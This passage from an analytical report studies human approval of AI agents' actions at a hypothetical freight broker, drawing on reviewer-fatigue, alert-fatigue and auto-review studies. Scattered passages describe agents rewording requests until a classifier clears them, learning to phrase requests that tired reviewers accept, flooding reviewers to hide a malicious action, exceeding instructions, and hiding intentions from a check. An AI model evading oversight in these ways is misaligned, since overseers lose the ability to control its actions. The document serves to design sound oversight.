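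In Sahoo's proposal for military agents, developers score each type of action for irreversibility, the commander sets the limit, and the agency buying the system verifies the scores and checks that nothing can bypass the limit. The agent has no part in scoring actions or setting the limit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a trigger needs a mechanism that the agent responds to, such as a monitor or a restriction in the operating system. Otherwise the trigger only records what the people in charge intended.

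An agent's own judgement can still be useful if it is used only to add referrals. The broker's agents should be free to refer a decision that no other test caught, since they may have information that the code and the officers lack. They should never be able to cancel a referral triggered by another test.

### A standard applied by a model

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files for a user. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve actions labelled "always", such as uploading a file, while those labelled "never", such as scrolling down a page, go ahead without approval. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because it could open a menu or buy a car, so a separate AI model decides whether to ask the user.

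That model follows a written standard under which an action needs approval if it is irreversible or "potentially harmful or impactful". The model must consider whether the action could affect anyone's safety or security, be hard to undo, compromise data or privacy, or affect other people in any impactful way. For example, submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, while typing an ordinary search query does not. When unsure, the model should request approval.

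Some of the examples conflict. One requires approval for code that creates files the user has not approved, but another exempts creating files, so a harmless script that saves an unapproved file fits both. The instruction to ask when unsure would probably settle that case. At the broker, it would send far too many bookings for approval, because nearly every booking is a purchase that affects someone outside the firm. The standard contains no amounts, so it treats a $50 booking and the $1.8 million haulage contract alike. It suits one person watching a browser, but an AI-staffed firm would have to add a minimum amount below which approval isn't needed.

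Mozannar and colleagues also had trouble deciding when their agents should interrupt the user for help. They had no reliable signal of the right moment, so they chose the wording through informal testing. The broker would have better data after a year, because it could check which unreferred decisions went wrong.

Yan's study of permission rules also tested an AI classifier, which gives some idea of how often a model misapplies this kind of category. Three people first labelled 120 software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting data, and by whether they handle sensitive data or affect others. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People can therefore apply such categories consistently, at least when working from a tool's written description, but it is easier to agree that a tool deletes data than that a particular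 deletion is dangerous.

The model matched the main label people had chosen for 90 per cent of 100 tools it had not seen, and their complete set of action labels for 69 per cent. Yan then simulated a user banning one category of action. The model let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the share wrongly let through only to 11 per cent and raised the share wrongly blocked to 7 per cent, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence. The test set was deliberately full of ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary set would probably produce fewer errors. However, none of the tool descriptions was written to deceive. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

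### Whether machines remove the distinction

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), argue that prediction technology will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. They expect lawmakers to state a goal and a machine to turn it into specific commands, called microdirectives, for each person at each moment. A driver, for example, would see a speed limit calculated for the road, the weather and the car. The law would then fit each case as closely as a standard does and be as clear in advance as a rule.

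In an approval system, the officers could state what they want to protect, and a model could answer "proceed" or "ask" before each action. Model judgements that cost two cents each already remove much of the expense that made standards impractical for frequent decisions. But the officers would still have to say how much a haulier's livelihood counts against the firm's profit, which is no easier to put into a goal than into a rule.

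The answers would also have to be consistent for the rule to be clear, and so far that is doubtful for hard cases. Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear cases received the same labels every time.

An agent can also exploit the model's inconsistency by rewording a request until it is cleared. If the model wrongly clears a dangerous contract one time in ten, and each rewording gets an independent answer, an agent that submits ten versions has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The broker should therefore keep the first answer for each underlying need, much as Yan's software stores the labels it gives each tool. It should also treat repeated rewording as a reason to involve an officer.

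AI makes judgement less expensive than it used to be, but someone still has to choose between a test that an outsider can check by arithmetic and one whose result depends on a model. For changes to the approval rule itself, which are rare and easy to recognise, the arithmetic test seems clearly better.

### An experiment with rules people set in advance

If officers write the triggers, the result also depends on whether they are willing to commit themselves. Yan's simulated-day experiment tested this on US residents who did not work in software. Seven of the agent's 18 actions overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

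One group of people reviewed every action, another began by setting "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of action, and a third had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
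| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by a model (3.2 to 25.8), though that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Without the people added later to the rule-setting group, the gap with case-by-case approval was larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 people remained in that group. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

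Most of the rules were "ask" rules, which returned people to case-by-case approval, but that only partly explains the result. The group that used only case-by-case approval blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach. If the rule-setters had refused the overreaching actions referred to them at the same rate, they would have blocked about 61 per cent in all, but they refused only a third. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule-setting group, people had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

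Yan's data cannot show why people who had already set rules were more lenient. Perhaps they felt protected and looked less carefully. They felt as much in control as the other groups, even though they blocked less.

Some of these people could have decided beforehand. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only ten of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they did not know what would come up that day. But people also often approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. In 56 cases, a person had said this before the task, set the rule to "ask", and then received the request. They approved 24 of those requests.

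The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or private data at stake. With four broad categories, people had little chance to write a precise rule. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Trained officers responsible for real losses might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to count "ask an officer" as a decision already made.

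In the group helped by a model, the model referred all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 necessary ones. The trigger therefore missed no overreach on this short script, but people then approved 46 per cent of the overreach it sent them.

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, it could offer to allow them permanently. The broker could do this for renewals with a familiar haulier, up to a fixed amount. But an officer who approves the same request ten times may have stopped reading after the third, in which case the standing permission would be based on requests the officer hadn't read. A different officer should examine the cases before confirming the new rule.

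## Why people approve what they should stop

A trigger can send the right decisions to the freight broker's officers and still achieve little if they approve the harmful ones along with the rest. Studies of airport screening, hospitals and AI agents have found low catch rates among the people assigned to check. These low rates have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four causes

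Sustained attention declines during long stretches of monotonous work, so an officer who examines the first request of a shift properly may skim the eightieth. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 per cent of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

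Habituation depends more on repetition than on time. People stop noticing a prompt that looks like the last fifty, and may click through it even when they aren't tired. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead hospital staff to dismiss alerts out of habit and overlook the ones that matter.

People who over-trust automation accept a system's proposal because they assume the system is right. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers assume that a coding agent will do what its plan says, and that code which passes its tests is correct. They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains agents on whether people approved their requests, the agents may learn to write the short, confident requests that tired reviewers accept. They do not test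 this claim.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 in an experiment where people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

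### Why better agents can mean worse reviewers

A well-behaved AI seldom proposes anything harmful, so its reviewers are looking for something rare. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

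Suppose the broker's officers review 10,000 requests and do as well as the players. If 1 per cent of the requests are harmful, the officers stop 92 of the 100 and let 8 through. If the broker then improves its agents so that only 0.1 per cent are harmful, the officers stop about 3 of the 10 and let 7 through. The agents now make a tenth as many harmful requests, but the officers approve almost as many of them as before. A $100 review used to pay for itself if each harmful request would cause a loss of at least about $11,000, and that figure is now about $370,000.

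When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift, but no significant change in how well people could tell targets from other items. Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat too high.

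Unlike someone looking for a gun in a bag, an officer approving a contract also has to judge what counts as harmful. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items into categories without learning whether their answers were right. When one category became rarer, they widened it, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. An officer who hardly ever sees a dangerous contract might therefore begin objecting to trivial faults. Across the search experiments, the low-prevalence effect was larger when people received feedback after every answer, presumably because they kept learning that there had been nothing to find. The broker's officers seldom get such prompt feedback, which may protect them a little from the effect.

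### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from a trial Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace individual approvals as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

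The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check, given the same commands, stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

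Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the check missed, lower than their overall rate. If this holds elsewhere, adding a hurried reviewer behind an automated check gains very little.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Declining vigilance and habituation could each explain this drop, although testers who had answered 50 requests may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their daily work, trusted the agent, or failed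 to see that the command was dangerous.

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits from the result. It reports that business users who adopt the check complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers did not have their own data or projects at stake, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 89 per cent is hard to judge because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless commands that the check would have blocked in the trial.

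Approving coding commands also differs from approving organisational decisions. Developers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day while trying to finish something else. An officer whose main job is to examine ten contracts a day should do better than 13.6 per cent. But a dangerous contract can look ordinary, whereas the commands in the trial were obviously dangerous to anyone who read and understood them.

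Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

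### Why users switch the prompts off

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle approval requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed deadlines and the number of requests, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do little damage.

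About 77 per cent of them looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it does not protect against a dangerous request that looks routine.

Some requests leave out information that even an attentive reader would need to judge them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that deleted, damaged or leaked files, or were able to. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not contain what the user needed to know. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. People mostly publish dramatic failures, so these counts do not show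 how often approval fails in ordinary use.

Agent products have given users few options between constant prompts and giving up control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five popular commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent prompts, and the usual alternative was an automated review that users had little ability to inspect or adjust. People who tire of the prompts therefore have an obvious reason to switch them off.

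### Hospitals, foreclosures and insurance claims

Hospitals have faced a version of this problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, but the doctor can override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of alerts about drug combinations. The rate ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent across studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that staff overrode 95 per cent of all alerts.

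Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 cases involving 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, and judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3 per cent) clinically relevant. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68 per cent appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the estimated share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients, so the harm from inappropriate overrides is largely unknown.

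Approval can also become a formality because an organisation wants it to. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home has to give the court a sworn statement from someone who has checked the borrower's records. During the housing crisis that began in 2007, large mortgage companies had employees sign these statements in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. In 2012 five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

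One person could not have checked 10,000 files a month, however well rested, so fatigue hardly explains robo-signing. Lawyers for homeowners exposed it by questioning the signers under oath about what they had read. Inspecting the signatures alone would not have revealed the problem, because every one was in place.

Hurried reviewers can refuse as easily as they approve. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process covered routine, low-cost procedures and took place after patients had received them, so it did not deny anyone care. This is more a defence of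 the software's matching than of the doctors' review. A doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, which is far less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer reported spending on each target, so the doctor's signature does not catch the software's mistakes.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

Anthropic's 97 per cent approval rate, which it takes as a sign that many users click without reading, would also result if users were careful and most requests were sound. Suppose four officers at the broker each review 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

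| Officer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but fallible | 8 | 12 | 98% |
| Refuses one in 50 at random | 0 or 1 | About 20 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third officers have the same approval rate, but one catches 80 per cent of harmful requests and the other about 2 per cent, so the approval rate alone does not show how well an officer catches them. Medical researchers have had similar trouble measuring alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, which requires someone to judge which responses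 were appropriate.

Planted test cases avoid that judgement, because whoever plants a case knows the right answer. The 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's trial, not the 97 per cent, suggests that people were clicking through. Airport baggage screeners already face such tests, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

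The broker could measure how often its officers catch harmful requests by planting 20 a month among the real ones, with software that cancels any that an officer approves. At $100 a review, this would cost $24,000 a year. If the officers caught 10 of the 20 in the first month, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. If they caught half of the 80 planted over four months, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 per cent.

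Planted cases also improve detection, at least in the laboratory. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. They found more of the rare real targets when the researchers planted extra ones, either throughout the task or in a burst halfway, and did so without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind the researchers planted more often. Planting inflated invoices may therefore do little to help an officer notice a contract with a missing break clause. The improvement seems to come from making targets appear more common, so a catch rate measured with planted cases may overstate how well officers perform when none are planted.

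As a second check, the broker can review approved decisions that later went wrong and ask whether the request gave the officer enough information to foresee this. This check uses real cases, but serious harm may be too rare, or emerge too late, to reveal a problem in time.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest quicker signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, complicated requests that take no longer than simple ones, and reviewers who stop asking for more information. These signs are easy to collect but also easy to fake, since an officer who knows that reviews are timed can leave a request open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. The broker could use these signs as a guide to where to plant more test cases, not as proof of carelessness.

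### What reduces the problem

The most obvious remedy is to remove useless alerts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that, in several studies, redesigning alerts reduced their number and raised the share that clinicians accepted, but says researchers still need to test whether clinicians feel less fatigued. The acceptance rate may also have risen only because the remaining alerts were better.

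Organisations find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. At the hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, regardless of its effect on doctors or patients, and they rarely retired one. The broker could avoid this by giving every trigger an expiry date and renewing it only if it has stopped something harmful, whether real or planted as a test.

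Separating serious alerts from minor ones may help too. One hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Staff intercepted 96.9 per cent of the problems behind mandatory alerts, 54.2 per cent of those behind warnings and about 1 per cent of those behind the 52,146 reminders, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the label. Still, the reminders achieved almost nothing, which suggests that requests an officer can safely ignore should probably be logged rather than sent for approval.

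Clearer requests should help when people do not understand what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows which files each command altered. It interrupts the user only before sensitive steps, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the file system held the changes for the user to reject, which helps only if the user notices the damage. The broker could similarly let its agents draft a month of bookings and show an officer the total effect on costs and hauliers before sending any.

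Requiring a written reason is supposed to make people think before they click. In the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7 per cent of overrides had no recorded reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons elsewhere, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about whether the clinician had considered the alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts and required justifications were feasible, but only in single-site studies. If officers can pick from a menu of stock reasons, they are likely to click one without thinking. The broker could instead ask them a question they can answer only by opening the file, such as when the haulier's insurance expires.

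Making people wait before they answer does not cure the low-prevalence effect, and neither does showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. Evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite studies in which two searchers missed fewer rare targets than one, while Becker and colleagues cite one study in which the second searcher did not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. A second officer is most useful when the two officers make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the harmful requests, together they catch 75 per cent, but the gain shrinks if both miss the same requests or each relies on the other.

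Motivation makes some difference. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained a cancer. When the researchers falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers, those people went on to miss fewer but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best had no effect on this task. In another experiment, explaining the medical importance of the search reduced misses. Each group had only about 20 people, but it would take the broker little effort to explain what went wrong the last time someone approved a bad contract.

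Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks and rotating people between tasks. They base these measures on research into automation and attention, and do not test them on people who approve agents' requests. Anthropic's figures suggest that if a break fully restored the testers' attention, their catch rate would return from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, and they would still approve five dangerous commands out of six. The broker should therefore rotate its officers, but expect more from sending them fewer requests and giving them time to read each one.

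## Setting the limit by what people can review

If the freight broker's four officers each spend six hours a day on approvals and ten minutes on each case, they can review 144 decisions a day. That is 0.144 per cent of the 100,000 actions its agents take each day. If 0.8 per cent of those actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the trigger for irreversible actions alone would send the officers 800 requests a day, more than five times what they can handle.

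Employees may not even have six hours for review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 agents at the company worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune.

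### Why officers need spare time

Requests do not arrive evenly, so officers who are nearly always busy build up long queues. Suppose each officer has a separate queue and takes requests in order, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and review times vary randomly around ten minutes. The average time from request to answer, in working hours, is then:

W = 1 / (6 − λ)

Here 6 is the number of reviews an officer can finish per hour, and λ is the average number of requests that arrive per hour. The last column of the table shows the result if all four officers share one queue.

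| Requests per officer per hour | Share of time busy | Average time, separate queues | Average time, shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 35 minutes |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 2.6 hours |

These are long-run averages, and at 5.9 requests an hour a queue that starts empty would take months to get that slow. At six or more an hour, the queue would never stop growing. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the one-hour average would fall to 35 minutes and the ten-hour average to about five hours. Having officers share a queue helps more, but only if any officer can judge any request.

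At five requests an hour each, the officers can review 120 decisions a day without long delays, so 120 is a more realistic limit than 144.

### How the threshold affects the catch rate

The formula for the value of a review gave a break-even loss of $200,000, on the assumption that officers catch half of harmful decisions. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, the break-even loss rises to $100 / (0.001 × 0.136), or about $735,000. Reviewing a decision that could lose $500,000 is worth $150 at the first catch rate and −$32 at the second.

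The right threshold therefore depends on how carefully officers read, which depends on how many requests the threshold sends them. At the broker, few decisions could cost more than $200,000, so the financial limit sends officers only one or two requests a day, and other triggers produce most of their workload. But suppose a much larger company also has four officers. They catch half of harmful requests when they receive up to 120 requests a day, and 13.6 per cent when they receive 400.

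| Threshold | Requests per day | Catch rate | Break-even loss at that catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 400 | 13.6% | $735,000 |
| $400,000 | 120 | 50% | $200,000 |
| $735,000 | 60 | 50% | $200,000 |

A $200,000 threshold overloads the officers, and most of their reviews cost more than they save. Raising it to $735,000 lets them review carefully again but leaves half their capacity unused. $400,000 is the best of the three because the officers receive as many requests as they can read properly. Decisions between $200,000 and $400,000 would also be worth reviewing carefully, but the officers don't have time.

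### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models the same problem for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or forbidden (31). An AI model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer stopped every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, the chance of stopping one fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

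| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review that let least harm through | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions for review let more dangerous ones go ahead unseen, while sending more wore the reviewer out.

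Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tire in this way. Turan took the idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used modelled fatigue curves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tried a different fatigue model and found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed strength of the fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Unlike Turan's fresh reviewer, Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

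Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so sending 64 to 72 per cent for review was reasonable. The broker should not copy those figures, because an organisation whose agents seldom do anything harmful should send a far smaller share.

Turan also reports that three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, but this difference may reflect little more than their instructions. The broker could learn more by giving two officers the same 50 requests and comparing their answers.

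### Ways to reduce the load

The table applies six options to the 800 daily requests about irreversible actions.

| Option | Effect at the broker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Officers review the 120 requests with the largest possible losses | The other 680 go ahead unreviewed |
| Review plans or totals | One request replaces several | An error in a single action may not show |
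| Hire reviewers | 27 officers could review all 800 | About $20 million a year at $100 a review |
| Slow the agents | 15,000 actions a day would produce 120 requests | The broker loses 85 per cent of its activity |
| Sample at random | 20 checks a day give 5,000 a year | Most harmful actions still go ahead |
| Let an automated check decide first | Perhaps a few dozen requests a day | An AI decides most of what people see |

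Raising the threshold is the simplest option and probably the best place to start. If the officers rushed through all 800 requests, they would catch 13.6 per cent of the total harm. If they reviewed only the largest 120, they would catch half the harm in those requests, which would be more overall provided those 120 held more than about 27 per cent of the expected loss. They very likely would, since possible losses in freight range from a few dollars to millions.

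Combining actions helps only if one review replaces several. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmlessly named file built from the raw invoices. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw the user's original restriction and a statement of the combined effect.

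The fuller screen raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds. People using it got through half as many requests per hour as people using the short prompt, so they stopped about 17 per cent fewer unsafe ones per hour. But if one combined request replaced six separate ones, total decision time would fall from 98 seconds to 33. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts had an unsafe approval rate of 32.5 per cent, and the difference between the log and the combined statement could have been due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so these catch rates are probably higher than officers would achieve in ordinary work.

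Hiring more officers gives each one more time per request, but harmful requests stay just as rare, so the low-prevalence effect remains. Slowing the agents works best as an automatic response to an unusual rush of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

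Such a limit also protects against deliberate flooding. In Turan's simulation, an attacker could hide a malicious action among harmless ones and wait for the reviewer to tire. Sending fewer routine actions for review made this attack harder but did not prevent it once the volume was high enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a flood of requests by either narrowing what the agents may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing their permissions seems better, because a second approver doubles the work when the officers have no time.

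### Letting an automated check decide first

Coding companies already use one AI system to review another's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so three reached a person. At the same rates, the broker's officers would receive 30 requests a day. The real number would probably be higher, because a freight broker can do much less of its work inside a sandbox.

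This low number depends on what the system does after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the broker would get 400 false alarms a day, over three times what its officers can review. Anthropic's system returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, and calls a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. The check in the coding tool Cursor also sends its objections to the agent first. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats.

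Anthropic's check also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The check has two stages. The quick first stage missed only 6.6 per cent of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. The slower second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more of the actions that should have been blocked. When the two stages disagree about an action with a large possible loss, the broker could send it to an officer.

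Critics can object that an automated check gives an AI the authority that the approval rule reserved for people. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its check "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's permissions stay the same. That does not answer the objection, because the swap removes the person the rule was meant to involve.

A better reply is that people can write the check's rules, choose which cases it may decide, and handle the ones it refers to them. Both companies let organisations change the rules, and at OpenAI an organisation's settings override an individual user's. Turan argues that people should delegate only specific categories of decision, by consent, and be able to withdraw that consent.

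This reply is convincing only if some decisions never depend on the check's approval. If the check wrongly clears an action, no officer sees it. The agent and the check may also make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their check does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless.

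At the broker, the check should be able to refuse or question a reserved decision, such as a dismissal or a change to the approval limits, but never approve one. It could approve smaller actions, which the officers would never have time to read. Officers should be able to overrule its refusals if they record a reason, because otherwise the check would have a veto over them.

The broker might then divide its 120 daily reviews like this:

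| Use | Reviews per day |
|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | 40 |
| Cases the automated check refers | 30 |
| Random sample of actions the check approved | 20 |
| Spare capacity for busy days | 30 |

The random sample would show how often the check is wrong and give officers practice with ordinary cases. If the reserved decisions regularly exceeded 40, the broker would have to hire another officer or slow its agents rather than pass the excess to the check.

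### When nobody answers

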